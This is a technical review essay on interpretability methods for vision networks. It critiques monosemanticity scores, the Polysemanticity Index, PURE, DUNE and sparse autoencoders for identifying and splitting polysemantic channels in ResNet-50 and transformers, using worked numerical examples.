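Any fixed number of top images suits some channels better than others. A channel for digital clocks may respond strongly to only 40 pictures in a dataset, so the other 60 images in its top 100 would have little to do with what it detects. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (Pach, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) avoids choosing a number by using all the images and giving more weight to those that activate the unit strongly.

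They first rescale the unit's activations so that its weakest response is 0 and its strongest is 1. If $\tilde{a}_n$ is the rescaled activation for image $n$ and $s_{nm}$ is the cosine similarity between the embeddings of images $n$ and $m$, the monosemanticity score is

$$\mathrm{MS} = \frac{\sum_{n<m} \tilde{a}_n \tilde{a}_m\, s_{nm}}{\sum_{n<m} \tilde{a}_n \tilde{a}_m}.$$

Suppose two car photographs and two cat photographs activate a unit, and cars and cats have embeddings at right angles. If all four activations are 1, the score is 0.33, the same as clarity. If the cat photographs reach only 0.2, the pair of cars has a weight of 1, the pair of cats 0.04, and each of the four mixed pairs 0.2. The score rises to 1.04/1.84, or about 0.57, because the weaker concept now lowers it by less.

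Pach and colleagues tested the score on vision transformers, not convolutional networks. They compared the original units with those of sparse autoencoders, which are designed to separate a layer's mixed features. The best original unit in each layer scored 0.01, while the best autoencoder units scored between 0.57 and 1.00. The widest autoencoders reached 1.00 in every layer examined. People also compared the top images of two units and chose the more focused set. Their choices agreed with the score in 82.8 per cent of cases, but when the two scores were less than 0.1 apart, agreement was 56.6 per cent, close to guessing.

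The gap between 0.01 and 1.00 probably exaggerates how much cleaner the autoencoder units are. The activations of a transformer unit without a ReLU can form a bell curve, which puts an ordinary image near the middle of the rescaled range, at about 0.5. Pairs of ordinary images then have a weight of about 0.25 each and vastly outnumber the pairs of strongly activating images, so the score comes close to the average similarity of random photographs, whatever the top images look like. An autoencoder unit has zero activation for most images, so those images get no weight. A unit that responds only to two nearly identical photographs would score close to 1. The score therefore depends on how often a unit is active as well as on what activates it. In a convolutional network the ReLU should reduce the problem, but a channel that responds a little to most images would still be affected.

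An earlier version of *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* prints a formula that divides by the number of pairs, while the later version divides by the sum of the weights. Under the earlier formula, a unit that responds to few images would score near zero even if the images were identical. Both versions report the same autoencoder scores of up to 1.00, and these scores are consistent only with the later formula.

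### How the embedding changes the score

All of these scores depend on the embedding network, because networks differ in how similar they make two random pictures. Filus and Pokuciński (2026), in *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence*, measured the average cosine similarity between pictures from a small version of ImageNet. It was 0.52 in CLIP, 0.33 in BLIP2 (another network for images and text) and 0.07 in DINOv3 (the successor to DINOv2). CLIP's embeddings all point in broadly the same direction, so even unrelated pictures look fairly similar. When they computed the monosemanticity score of the same autoencoder units with each of the three networks, CLIP gave the highest values and DINOv3 the lowest.

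The SemanticLens polysemanticity score is even more sensitive to this shared direction, because adding up the embeddings in a cluster strengthens what they have in common and averages out their differences. Take 30 pictures with no common theme, where every pair has the similarity $b$, and divide them arbitrarily into two groups of 15. The cosine between the two sums is

$$\frac{15\,b}{1 + 14\,b}.$$

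For CLIP's average of 0.52, this is 0.94, which gives a polysemanticity of 0.06. For DINOv3's average of 0.07, it is 0.53, which gives a polysemanticity of 0.47. Actual polysemanticity scores would be higher, because a clustering algorithm would look for a better split than an arbitrary one. But a channel whose images have nothing in common could still look almost monosemantic with CLIP and half polysemantic with DINOv3. Dreyer and colleagues, like Pach and colleagues, mostly use DINOv2, which is probably less affected than CLIP. Scores are still comparable only if they come from the same embedding, and it helps to know what random pictures would score.

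Filus and Pokuciński propose a score that needs no embedding network. They describe each image by the set of autoencoder units that it activates above their average. For each pair of images that activate the unit under study, they divide the number of units in both sets by the number in at least one. The score is the average of this ratio over the pairs. A unit for bird wings should score high, because its images also tend to activate units for beaks and feathers.

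In one example, a unit responding to a mixture of animals, textures, boats and food had an overlap score of 0.05, and one responding to islands and musical instruments had 0.12. Their embedding-based scores were both near 0.3, but in the opposite order. With a convolutional version of DINOv3, the two kinds of score mostly agreed, with rank correlations above 0.75 for 16 of the 18 autoencoders. One could try the same approach on the channels of a convolutional network, but the other channels in the layer would have to replace the autoencoder units, and many of those channels also respond to several concepts. Two pictures may also overlap because they share a context rather than a concept, such as a cat and a car photographed in the same kind of street.

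### The Polysemanticity Index, step by step

A score can also mislead because almost any set of pictures shows some clustering by chance. *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*, the earlier of Gupta and Kumar's two papers, addresses this by comparing each measurement with what random data would give. Its Polysemanticity Index combines three measurements. Gupta and Kumar applied it to every channel in the last two stages of ResNet-50, using pictures from Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes.

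The method first finds the 50 places in the whole collection where a channel responds most strongly, cuts out a patch around each, and embeds the patches with CLIP. It then runs k-means four times, with two, three, four and five clusters, and rates each result with the silhouette coefficient. For one patch, let $a$ be its average distance to the other patches in its cluster and $b$ its average distance to those in the nearest other cluster. Its silhouette is

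$$s = \frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)},$$

which is close to 1 if the patch lies much nearer to its own cluster, and negative if it lies nearer to the other one. The method keeps the number of clusters with the highest average silhouette, and that average is the geometric score $S$. If no clustering has a positive average, $S$ is zero.

The silhouette can also be high for a continuum without groups, at least in an example as small as the four vectors used earlier. With cosine distance, two tight pairs at right angles have a silhouette of 1. Vectors at 0°, 30°, 60° and 90°, split in the middle, have an average silhouette of 0.70, with 0.82 for each of the outer two and 0.58 for each of the inner two. The method also cannot select a single cluster, because the silhouette needs a second cluster for comparison.

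The class score $Q$ measures how well the clusters match the class labels of the images. It is the normalised mutual information

$$Q = \frac{2\, I(y; l)}{H(y) + H(l)},$$

where $y$ stands for the classes and $l$ for the clusters. $H$ is the entropy, the average uncertainty about a label, and $I$ is how much knowing the cluster reduces the uncertainty about the class. If 25 patches come from one class and 25 from another, and the clusters separate them perfectly, $Q$ is 1. If each cluster instead contains two classes in equal numbers, $Q$ is 0.67, because the cluster no longer determines the class.

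The naming score $D$ is meant to show whether each cluster has a clear meaning. Gupta and Kumar put each of the 200 class names and 67 general concepts into six sentence templates, making 1,602 prompts. For each cluster, they average the patch embeddings and find the two prompts whose CLIP embeddings are most similar to the average. $D$ is the difference between these two similarities, averaged over the clusters. A large difference should mean that one prompt fits the cluster much better than any other.

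The last step compares each of the three scores with 20 random versions of the data. If the random versions have mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the calibrated version of a score $X$ is

$$\hat{X} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}, \qquad z = \frac{X - \mu}{\sigma}.$$

A score at chance becomes 0.5, and one two standard deviations above chance becomes 0.88. The index is the product $\hat{S}\hat{Q}\hat{D}$, so a channel at chance on all three scores gets 0.125, and a channel must score well on all three to reach a high index.

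Gupta and Kumar report that the index separates real channels from randomised data with an AUROC of 0.987 in the last stage and 0.940 in the stage before it. (Their text gives 0.599 for the last stage in one place, which contradicts their table.) The geometric score alone does slightly better than the full index, with 1.000 and 0.960.

These numbers show, as expected, that the top patches of real channels are not random. The AUROC doesn't measure how well the scores separate channels with several concepts from channels with one, which would be more useful. A channel that encodes only dog faces would also differ from random data, since its patches form sub-groups by pose and breed that match the class labels.

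### Problems with the calibration and the naming score

The geometric score's comparison with chance does not work as the paper describes it. The random versions come from applying one random rotation to all of a channel's embeddings. A rotation preserves the distances between embeddings, as Gupta and Kumar note, and the silhouette depends only on those distances. Every rotated version therefore has the same $S$ as the original, apart from small differences due to the random starting points of k-means. The calibrated score would then be about 0.5 for every channel, and its AUROC would also be about 0.5. Since the reported values are 1.000 and 0.960, the experiment must have used some other kind of random data, and we can't interpret the calibrated score without knowing which kind.

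If each embedding had its own rotation, for example, the random data would be unrelated directions in a 512-dimensional space, with almost no clusters, and nearly any set of photographs would score higher. A fairer baseline would be real patches from images chosen without regard to the channel, because these would cluster as much as photographs ordinarily do in CLIP's space.

The 50 places are chosen by ranking all positions in all images together, so they can include several neighbouring positions from the same image. Their patches would look almost alike and carry the same class label, which would raise both $S$ and $Q$ even without a second concept. SemanticLens avoids this problem by selecting whole images first.

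The naming score $D$ compares the two best prompts for each cluster but doesn't compare the clusters with each other. If the best prompt for both clusters is about wheels and fits much better than the next one, $D$ is high even though both clusters have the same name. $D$ can also be low for a clear cluster, because each concept appears in six templates. The two best prompts may be wordings of the same concept, such as "a photo of a wheel" and "a picture of a wheel", and their similarities will then be almost equal.

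Gupta and Kumar present channel 1721 in the last stage, which responds to dog faces, as an example of a lower index. They attribute its low $D$ to its clusters differing only in pose and viewpoint. But $D$ could instead be low because Tiny-ImageNet includes several dog breeds whose names fit the faces about equally well. Their example of a polysemantic channel is 1680, whose patches divide 54 to 46 between column-like vertical structures and backgrounds of foliage or texture. That split looks like a real mixture, although $D$ could have been high even if the two clusters did not differ in meaning.

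### Are deeper channels more polysemantic?

Channels in the last stage had much higher index values than those in the stage before it. The median in the last stage was above the 75th percentile of the earlier one, and a statistical test put the probability of such a difference arising by chance far below one in a million. Gupta and Kumar conclude that structured polysemanticity emerges with depth, as networks pack complex concepts into fewer neurons. (The last stage actually has twice as many channels as the one before it.)

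The index itself could produce this trend. High-scoring channels in the earlier stage respond to textures such as fur and stripes or to patterns such as latticework, while those in the last stage respond to dog faces, car wheels and bird wings. Fur and stripes occur in many classes, so the patches that excite an earlier channel can come from many classes. If all 50 patches come from different classes and the clusters are the same size, $Q$ is 0.30 whichever patches each cluster contains. The method calibrates this score by shuffling the cluster labels, which also gives 0.30 every time. The calibrated $\hat{Q}$ is therefore 0.5, and the whole index cannot exceed 0.5. This is true even if half the patches show stripes and the other half show latticework. A channel in the last stage can score much higher because it is closer to the classifier and its patches are more likely to come from a few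 classes.

The naming score probably has a similar bias, because 200 of the 267 concepts in its prompts are class names. The geometric score also separated real from random data better in the last stage, so the trend may not come entirely from the other two scores. But CLIP may separate objects better than textures, and it is unclear what random data the geometric score used. A higher index in deeper channels is therefore good evidence that their strongest patches match classes and names more closely, but much weaker evidence that the channels mix more concepts.

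The rankings are also unstable. Gupta and Kumar recomputed the index with fewer patches and compared the channel rankings with those from 50 patches. The rank correlation was 0.21 with 10 patches and 0.42 with 40, although the 40 strongest patches are all among the 50. They describe the rankings both as robust to reasonable changes and as sensitive to the number of patches, and the second description fits these results better. For 200 channels, they also recomputed $D$ with a different text encoder, and the rank correlation with the original was only 0.21. Someone using the index to choose the 20 most polysemantic channels for closer study would probably get a rather different 20 after a small change in the settings.

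Most of the channels with a high index had two or three clusters, and very few had four or five. Gupta and Kumar take this as evidence that a polysemantic channel usually mixes only a few concepts. However, the method cannot return fewer than two clusters, and a concept that excites the channel only slightly less than the others will probably have few patches among the 50.

### Swapping one patch for another

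To test whether the patches cause the strong responses, Gupta and Kumar chose ten channels with high index values from the last stage. For each channel, they took an image, replaced the patch that most excited the channel with another patch, and measured how much the response at that place changed.

| What they changed | Change in the channel's response |
|---|---|
| Patch from the same cluster at the same place | Increase of 0.15 on average |
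| Patch from the channel's other cluster | Decrease |
| Patch from an unrelated channel | Decrease |
| Patch from the same cluster at a different place | Almost none at the original place |

The increase of 0.15 is relative to the channel's typical range of activation. Another control, which changed a different part of the image, suggested that editing the image did not by itself explain the increase. The difference between the matching patch and each control was statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. So the content of the patches affects these channels, which the top images alone could not establish.

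The decrease for patches from the other cluster is harder to explain, because patches in both clusters excite the channel strongly. If the cat-and-car channel responds to cat faces and to car fronts, replacing a cat face with a car front should leave the response high. Gupta and Kumar interpret the decrease as a sign that the channel is tuned to one particular prototype, but a polysemantic channel should respond to either. The response may decrease because the rest of the image matters too. A car front pasted onto a cat's body lacks the usual road and wheels, and a channel in the last stage can also respond to those. If so, the matching patch may produce a higher response partly because it fits its new surroundings.

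The result for the moved patch doesn't show that location matters to the channel, as Gupta and Kumar argue it does. The filter is the same everywhere, so a moved patch should excite the channel at its new place, and measuring at the original place would miss that response. Results for channels with a low index would also help. If swapping patches within the sub-groups of a dog-face channel gave the same pattern, the test would confirm that the clusters are visually coherent but not that the index picks out polysemantic channels.

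### What the strongest responses leave out

The 50 or 100 strongest responses are a tiny part of what a channel does. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, measured this in ResNet-50 by setting one channel at a time to zero. They recorded how much zeroing the channel changed the network's accuracy and its loss, a measure of how wrong its class probabilities are, on each of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. They then ranked the images by how strongly they activated the channel and added up the sizes of the changes, starting with the highest-ranked image.

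| Images included, strongest first | Share of the total effect, all channels | Share in the last stage |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 per cent (100 images) | 1.5 per cent | 2.0 per cent |
| 2 per cent | 10.2 per cent | 13.6 per cent |
| 10 per cent | 31.4 per cent | 39.4 per cent |
| 50 per cent | 77.5 per cent | 84.6 per cent |

In the last stage, an image among the top 100 has about ten times the effect of an average image, but about 98 per cent of a channel's effect comes from images that a score based on the top 100 leaves out. Some of that effect may not be meaningful, because the calculation adds up changes whether they improve or worsen the prediction, and thousands of small, unsystematic changes can produce a large total.

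Some of the weaker responses involve a different concept. Channel 136 in the last stage responds most strongly to snow and skiing, and less strongly to dog-like animals. Its top patches would show winter sports, so both SemanticLens and the Polysemanticity Index could easily score it as monosemantic. The two themes may be partly related, since photographs of sledges often include both dogs and snow. Channel 140 responds to different kinds of bird at different strengths, and Oikarinen and Weng count it as mostly monosemantic. Images that excite a channel moderately can therefore add a second concept or just more examples of the first.

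La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, also found that the concepts matched to a unit depend on the range of activations examined. Earlier methods had usually matched concepts only to the highest 0.5 per cent of a unit's activations. La Rosa and colleagues divided the activations into several ranges and searched for the combination of labelled concepts that best matched each range. They found that lowering the threshold favoured some types of concept over others, and they warn that a unit can seem uninterpretable at high activations and interpretable at lower ones, or the other way round. Gupta and Kumar acknowledge that their index may miss concepts that appear only at moderate activations.

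Including more images would not solve the problem. Oikarinen and Weng had already looked at weaker responses in *CLIP-Dissect* (2022), a method for naming channels. They found that the names fitted the top 0.1 per cent of images well, but that the top 1 and 5 per cent began to show quite different things. Low-level concepts such as colours stayed more consistent than high-level ones. They note that this is partly to be expected, because a dataset has a limited number of images of each high-level concept. The ImageNet validation set, for example, has 50 images per class. A perfect detector for one class could fill the top 0.1 per cent with that class, but at least 450 of the 500 images in the top 1 per cent must show something else.

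For such a detector, the other images would be near misses, such as wolves in a channel for huskies. A score that included them would give a good channel a lower clarity and perhaps a second cluster. The dogs in channel 136 could be near misses, if the channel has learned that sledge dogs and snow go together, or they could be a separate concept. The ranking of images fits both explanations, so telling them apart takes other evidence, such as the incoming connections that *PURE* compares.

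## Scores and splits computed from a channel's incoming connections

A channel's connections to the layer below show what produced each of its responses. Several methods assume that when two concepts excite the same channel, they do so through different channels in the layer below. Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues (2026) state this assumption in *DUNE* and use it to split channels into parts.

Suppose a channel takes its input from three channels below it, for fur, glowing digits and rounded outlines, with weights 4, 3 and 2. On a photograph of a dog, their activities are (2, 0, 1), and on a photograph of a clock they are (0, 3, 1). Multiplying the activities by the weights gives the contribution vectors (8, 0, 2) and (0, 9, 2), which add up to responses of 10 and 11. The responses are almost the same, but the contribution vectors hardly overlap:

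$$\cos = \frac{8 \cdot 0 + 0 \cdot 9 + 2 \cdot 2}{\sqrt{68}\,\sqrt{85}} \approx 0.05$$

A second dog with more visible fur and activities of (3, 0, 1) would have the contribution vector (12, 0, 2), which has a cosine of 0.997 with the first dog's vector. A clustering algorithm could therefore separate the dogs from the clocks without any information about what the pictures show.

### Clustering the activations of a whole layer

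An earlier method uses activations from the channel's own layer instead of the layer below. In *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors*, O'Mahony, Andrearczyk and colleagues (2023) worked with Inception V3, a successor of InceptionV1, and mainly studied a layer of 2,048 channels near its end. They ran 130 images from each ImageNet class through the network and averaged each activation map into one number, so a vector of 2,048 numbers represents each image.

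For a given channel, the method takes the 100 images that activate it most and measures the Euclidean distances between their vectors. Agglomerative clustering starts with each image in its own group and merges the closest groups until the remaining ones are farther apart than a set threshold. The method then runs k-means with the resulting number of groups, removes outliers and drops any group with fewer than five images. The mean vector of each remaining group, scaled to length one, is a concept vector, a direction in the layer's activation space that usually combines many channels.

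Channel 35 responded to apples, sports scenes and a net-like pattern. Only three images showed the net, so the method dropped that group and returned two concepts. Channel 16 produced a single group of elliptical shapes. Channel 1, like the unit that puzzled Nguyen and colleagues, responded to underwater pictures. The method split these into scuba divers and general underwater scenes such as coral, but the two groups merged at a higher distance threshold. O'Mahony and colleagues take this case as a hint that it may help to view concepts as varying continuously. The method doesn't require the number of concepts in advance, but the user still influences that number through the threshold.

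The activation vector also describes the whole picture, including parts unrelated to the channel under study. For example, one channel of a ResNet responds to vegetation on the horizon. Some of the images that activate it most strongly also contain aeroplanes and others contain boats, which other channels in the layer respond to. The activation vectors for these images therefore lie far apart, even though the channel responds to the same thing in each. Dreyer and colleagues give this example in *PURE* to explain why they cluster contributions instead.

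### Virtual units in PURE

For a given channel, PURE computes activation times gradient for every channel in the layer below, which gives each image a contribution vector specific to the given channel. Dreyer and colleagues applied it to the last layer before the classifier in ResNet-34, ResNet-50 and ResNet-101. For each channel, they took the 100 images that activate it most strongly and divided their contribution vectors into two clusters with k-means. Each cluster centre defines a "virtual" unit, and a new image belongs to the unit whose centre is closest to its contribution vector. The network stays the same. In ResNet-50, this divided channel 2 into one unit for hairy dogs and one for mazes, and channel 1381 into one for printed letters and one for orcas.

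To compare methods, Dreyer and colleagues cropped the images to the relevant regions and measured the distances between the CLIP embeddings of the crops. A good split has small distances within clusters and large distances between them. PURE did better than activation clustering on all three networks and almost as well as clustering the crops' DINOv2 embeddings directly. Its advantage over activation clustering also held with three, four or five clusters. With more clusters, the distances within clusters fell, as they would for almost any data. The distances between clusters often fell too, which they take as a sign that most channels are fairly monosemantic.

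They also estimated how many channels in ResNet-50 are polysemantic. Splitting a channel's patches into two groups made each group more uniform for most channels, but the improvement was clearly larger for a few hundred of the 2,048. This estimate doesn't depend on the assumption about incoming connections, because they clustered the patches' CLIP embeddings rather than the contributions. It also has no exact cut-off. O'Mahony and colleagues found some polysemanticity in most of the Inception V3 channels they analysed. Because the two studies used different criteria as well as different networks, their results don't show that Inception V3 mixes concepts more.

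Splitting improved ResNet-34's channels less than those of the larger networks. This is also puzzling, because ResNet-34 has only 512 channels in this layer, and the SemanticLens scores had suggested more mixing in a similarly narrow network. Dreyer and colleagues leave the comparison of architectures to later work.

### Dog ears and toy windmills

PURE and CLIP sometimes disagree about how to group a channel's images. For two channels, many of the images that activated the channel most strongly came from a single class, lacewings in one case and buckeyes in the other. These images had such similar contribution vectors that k-means put them in one cluster and all the other images in a second. PURE fails in these cases because the images in the second cluster need not have a common theme.

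Channel 271, by contrast, seems to respond to triangular shapes, which occur in both dog ears and toy windmills. CLIP separates the photographs of dogs from those of windmills, as most people would, but the contribution vectors do not. This is expected if the same upstream channels detect the triangle in both.

If the channel does detect triangles, the CLIP test penalises PURE for correctly leaving it unsplit, and would favour a method that wrongly split it. Dreyer and colleagues acknowledge this disadvantage of evaluating with CLIP, and ask whether the aim should be to separate images that look different or images that the model processes differently. The problem affects abstract concepts most, since CLIP tends to group images of them by the objects shown. PURE's advantage over activation clustering in the CLIP test therefore shows that it is better at separating visibly different things,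 but not necessarily at finding the right number of concepts. One could test the triangle interpretation with drawings of plain triangles, which contain neither dogs nor windmills.

### Digital clocks and cauliflowers

*Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Hesse, Fischer and colleagues, 2025) uses class labels to look for channels that encode two concepts in the last convolutional layer of ResNet-50. A channel is relevant to a class if it accounts for more than 3 per cent of the attribution of the class score in at least 75 per cent of the class's training images. The average share among the layer's 2,048 channels is about 0.05 per cent, so only unusually important channels qualify. A channel relevant to two classes is a candidate for encoding two concepts.

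The two classes may share a concept, as two breeds of dog do. To rule this out, Hesse and colleagues average the contribution vectors over all training images of each class. A channel $c$ is $\gamma$-polysemantic for classes $t_1$ and $t_2$ if

$$\cos\big(\bar{R}_c(t_1),\, \bar{R}_c(t_2)\big) < \gamma,$$

where $\bar{R}_c(t)$ is the average contribution vector for class $t$. They set $\gamma$ to 0.5. Channel 1660 is relevant to digital clocks and cauliflowers, and its two average vectors have a cosine of 0.47.

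That is just below the threshold, which Hesse and colleagues chose by hand. To support their choice, they compared the cosines with distances in WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning. Almost all pairs of classes with a cosine below 0.5 were far apart in WordNet, so the method rarely counts two similar classes as two concepts. The comparison is less informative about the polysemantic channels the method misses. Unrelated classes can have a cosine above 0.5 if their concepts share many upstream channels. The method also can't detect two concepts that occur within the same class, or a concept that matters little to any class score.

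Hesse and colleagues then replace the channel with three new ones. The first loses the incoming weights that mainly serve the second concept, and the second loses those that mainly serve the first. Both keep the weights that serve neither concept in particular, so adding the two channels would count those weights twice. The third channel, called the residual, contains only these shared weights, and the network subtracts its output from the sum of the other two. For the dog-and-clock channel, the new weights would be (4, 0, 2), (0, 3, 2) and (0, 0, 2). On the dog, the three channels give 10, 2 and 2, which combine to the original response of 10 + 2 − 2 = 10.

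The method was tested on validation images, using all the channels that it had identified as polysemantic in this layer.

 The table gives the activation of each new channel as a percentage of the original channel's activation.

| | First new channel | Second new channel | Residual channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images of the first class | 114 | −9 | about 0 |
| Images of the second class | −21 | 125 | about 0 |

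(The paper's text swaps the −9 and the −21, but the table's arrangement fits better because the figures for each class should add up to about 100.) Each new channel closely follows the original on its own class and barely activates on the other. For channel 1660, synthetic images also show the clock and the cauliflower more separately after the split, although the clock image still contains faint cauliflower patterns. Hesse and colleagues suspect that the weights shared by both channels cause these patterns.

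These results show that the split carries over to new images of the same classes, but not that the channel encoded two concepts. Any channel with two distinct groups of inputs would split about as cleanly, whatever those groups represent.

### Dividing the weights in DUNE

Bağcı and colleagues, a group that includes Hesse, use neither class labels nor the residual channel. Their method, DUNE, handles linear layers and convolutions whose filters cover a single position, such as the last layer of each ResNet-50 block. In these layers, the response before the ReLU is a weighted sum plus a constant bias, so each upstream channel contributes exactly its weight times its activity. Other methods use the same product outside convolutional networks. For example, *Tackling Polysemanticity with Neuron Embeddings* (2024) clusters it hierarchically, which also shows the distance at which two groups merge.

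DUNE collects the positions in the probing dataset where a unit responds most strongly and scales each contribution vector to length one so that only its direction matters. It then clusters the vectors with HDBSCAN, a density-based algorithm. For each cluster $c$, it averages the vectors into $r^{(c)}$, giving more weight to those that clearly belong to the cluster.

Next, DUNE divides each incoming weight among the clusters. A set $S$ of clusters wins the weight from upstream channel $j$ if

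$$\rho \cdot \min_{c \in S} |r_j^{(c)}| \;>\; \max_{c' \notin S} |r_j^{(c')}|,$$

where $\rho$ is a number between 0 and 1. The smallest winning set shares the weight equally among its members. If no set wins, all clusters share it. DUNE divides the bias in a similar way, and each cluster becomes a subunit with its own weights.

In the dog-and-clock channel, the average vectors are about (0.97, 0, 0.24) and (0, 0.98, 0.22). The dog subunit gets the first weight and the clock subunit gets the second. With $\rho = 0.5$, they split the third equally, because half of 0.24 is less than 0.22.

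| Channel | Weights | Response to the dog | Response to the clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (4, 3, 2) | 10 | 11 |
| Dog subunit | (4, 0, 1) | 9 | 1 |
| Clock subunit | (0, 3, 1) | 1 | 10 |

With $\rho = 1$, the dog subunit would get the whole third weight because 0.24 is slightly larger than 0.22. DUNE chooses $\rho$ separately for each unit, to make each subunit respond as strongly as possible to its own cluster compared with the other clusters.

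The subunits' responses add up exactly to the original response if the network sums them before applying the ReLU. This keeps the network's predictions the same, but it isn't evidence that the subunits correspond to concepts, because any division of the weights, even a random one, would do the same.

Bağcı and colleagues compared DUNE with a random division of the weights on DINOv2, a transformer rather than a convolutional network. One of their measures is a coherence score, the average similarity of the 100 images that activate a unit most, weighted by activation. It was 36.2 for the original units, 35.7 after random division and 64.9 with DUNE. So having more units does not by itself make them more coherent, and the contributions contain useful information about how to divide the weights.

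In one run, DUNE split 673 of the 768 units in the last layer of DINOv2. That is a much larger proportion than the few hundred of 2,048 channels in ResNet-50, but it depends on the settings. With the 60,000 strongest positions for each unit, the run produced about four subunits per original unit. Using 400,000 positions produced about eight, and also reducing the minimum cluster size from 1,000 positions to 750 produced more than eleven. Bağcı and colleagues adjusted these settings to match the size of the methods they were comparing, so the number of subunits is not a count of a unit's concepts, even though the algorithm determines it automatically.

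### Sparse autoencoders on InceptionV1

Sparse autoencoders take a different approach. They decompose the activations of a whole layer instead of splitting one channel at a time. The autoencoder approximates each activation vector $x$ as

$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i,$$

where $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ and $f_i(x)$ is its strength. There are usually more features than channels, but only a few should be active at once. Training therefore minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the strengths, or allows only a fixed number of features to be active. Unlike PURE and DUNE, the method does not use the layer below.

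In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) trained autoencoders on five early layers of the network. InceptionV1 has a well-known family of channels that each detect curves at a particular orientation, but some orientations have no channel. Gorton found features that respond to curves at several of the missing orientations. The network represents these curves through combinations of channels, so someone looking at one channel at a time would not find them.

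Another channel responds to curves in two very different orientations. The autoencoder divided it mainly into three features, one for each orientation and one that still responded to both. Gorton suspected that the third was an error and trained two more autoencoders with stronger penalties. The double-curve feature then responded more weakly, and the two single-curve features responded more strongly. This supports the suspicion but also means that the split depends on the penalty. Another channel, which responds to boundaries and does so more strongly when there is fur on one side, split into a general boundary detector and one specific to fur. It is debatable whether that channel encoded two concepts or a single boundary concept with a stronger response to fur.

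Features can also spread over many channels. InceptionV1 divides its later layers into parallel branches with filters of different sizes, and in autoencoders trained on a whole layer, many features extend over several branches. Gorton had at first trained autoencoders on single branches, expecting each feature to stay within one. DUNE handles features that spread over many channels less well because it splits each unit separately. If ten units share a feature, DUNE may produce ten subunits for it, a redundancy that Bağcı and colleagues acknowledge.

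Gorton presents these results as examples, not as a systematic evaluation. An autoencoder also only approximates the original activations, and retraining it can change its features. In repeated runs on DINOv2, the similarity between the features ranged from 13 to 87 per cent for different autoencoders and was 92 per cent for DUNE. DUNE has an advantage in this comparison because it has no random starting values.

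### How DUNE compares with autoencoders

Besides coherence, Bağcı and colleagues measured how well a single concept predicts a unit's activation on new images, using a test from Oikarinen and Weng. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations, expressed as a percentage. Because it covers all the test images, it reflects the weaker responses that are left out of scores based only on the images that activate the unit most. A third measure, $R^2$, is the share of the variation in the original activations that a method reproduces.

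Most of the experiments use transformers, but one uses ConvNeXt V2, a modern convolutional network. The table shows both, with three of the autoencoders.

| Method | DINOv2: coherence | DINOv2: prediction | DINOv2: $R^2$ | ConvNeXt V2: coherence | ConvNeXt V2: prediction | ConvNeXt V2: $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original units | 36.2 | 10.5 | 100 | 9.9 | 18.2 | 100 |
| DUNE | 64.9 | 34.1 | 100 | 32.7 | 18.5 | 100 |
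| Matching Pursuit autoencoder | 56.9 | 31.8 | 90.3 | 30.4 | 33.0 | 84.0 |
| BatchTopK autoencoder | 50.6 | 30.0 | 89.2 | 25.7 | 29.8 | 84.8 |
| Archetypal autoencoder | 51.6 | 33.0 | 84.8 | 17.4 | 19.1 | 73.9 |

On DINOv2, DUNE has the best scores and reproduces the activations exactly. Its lead in coherence partly depends on the measure, which compares images in the network's own activation space. When Bağcı and colleagues instead used CLIP embeddings and the two SemanticLens scores, DUNE scored 68.0 for clarity and the best autoencoder 65.5, and their polysemanticity scores were nearly equal. Even the best prediction score is a modest correlation of 0.34, so one concept accounts for about 12 per cent of the variation in a unit's activation.

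The comparison also included a variant that clusters raw activations, much as O'Mahony and colleagues do. It reached a coherence of 80.1, well above DUNE, but a prediction score of only 25.7. Bağcı and colleagues point out that this variant takes its directions from the same space in which they measure coherence. High coherence alone is therefore weak evidence for a good split. Replacing HDBSCAN, the density-based clustering method in DUNE, with k-means lowered coherence to 52.7 but raised the prediction score slightly, to 35.6.

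The results on ConvNeXt V2 are much less favourable to DUNE. It again has the highest coherence, but its prediction score is almost the same as the original units', and all four autoencoders tested on this network scored higher. Three vision-language models also compared pairs of top-image sets for coherence, and DUNE ranked fourth of six methods, behind three autoencoders. Its subunits seem to have more similar top images without being easier to describe over their whole range.

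Exact recovery also brings less practical benefit on ConvNeXt V2. With the autoencoders' reconstructions, the network lost less than 0.1 percentage points of its 86.7 per cent accuracy, while DINOv2 lost between 1.4 and 3 points with the same four autoencoders. The ConvNeXt V2 result covers only one layer of one convolutional network, so it doesn't establish that DUNE works worse on convolutional networks in general. But the strong results on transformers may not hold for ResNet-50.

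*SPICE*, by Lee and colleagues, compares architectures more directly. It avoids attribution rules that apply to only one type of network, so the same procedure can measure polysemanticity in convolutional networks and transformers. The paper uses this procedure to study how polysemanticity varies with depth and architecture, and how it forms through "distinct computational pathways", an idea close to the assumption behind PURE and DUNE.

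### One concept by two routes

The assumption fails if one concept reaches a channel through different upstream channels, as in InceptionV1's detectors for dog heads in any pose. Bozoukov (2025), in *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, reports a similar case among autoencoder features. Features for animals facing left and for animals facing right in one layer both feed a feature in the next layer that detects animal faces. Bozoukov describes a way to trace such links by removing the activity most related to a feature and looking for the largest change in the next layer.

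The dog-and-clock example shows why the contributions can't reveal the difference. Suppose the three upstream channels detect left-facing heads, right-facing heads and fur, with the same weights and activities as before. The contribution vectors for a left-facing and a right-facing dog are then (8, 0, 2) and (0, 9, 2), with a cosine of 0.05. PURE would create two virtual units, and DUNE would produce two clean subunits whose sum is exactly the original response, even though most people would say that the channel detects one concept, dog heads.

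The class averages that Hesse and colleagues use partly protect against this. If two breeds of dog each face left in half of their pictures and right in the other half, both breeds have the average contribution vector (4, 4.5, 2), so the cosine is 1 and the channel does not count as polysemantic. This protection requires class labels and works only if both classes show the variation in similar proportions.

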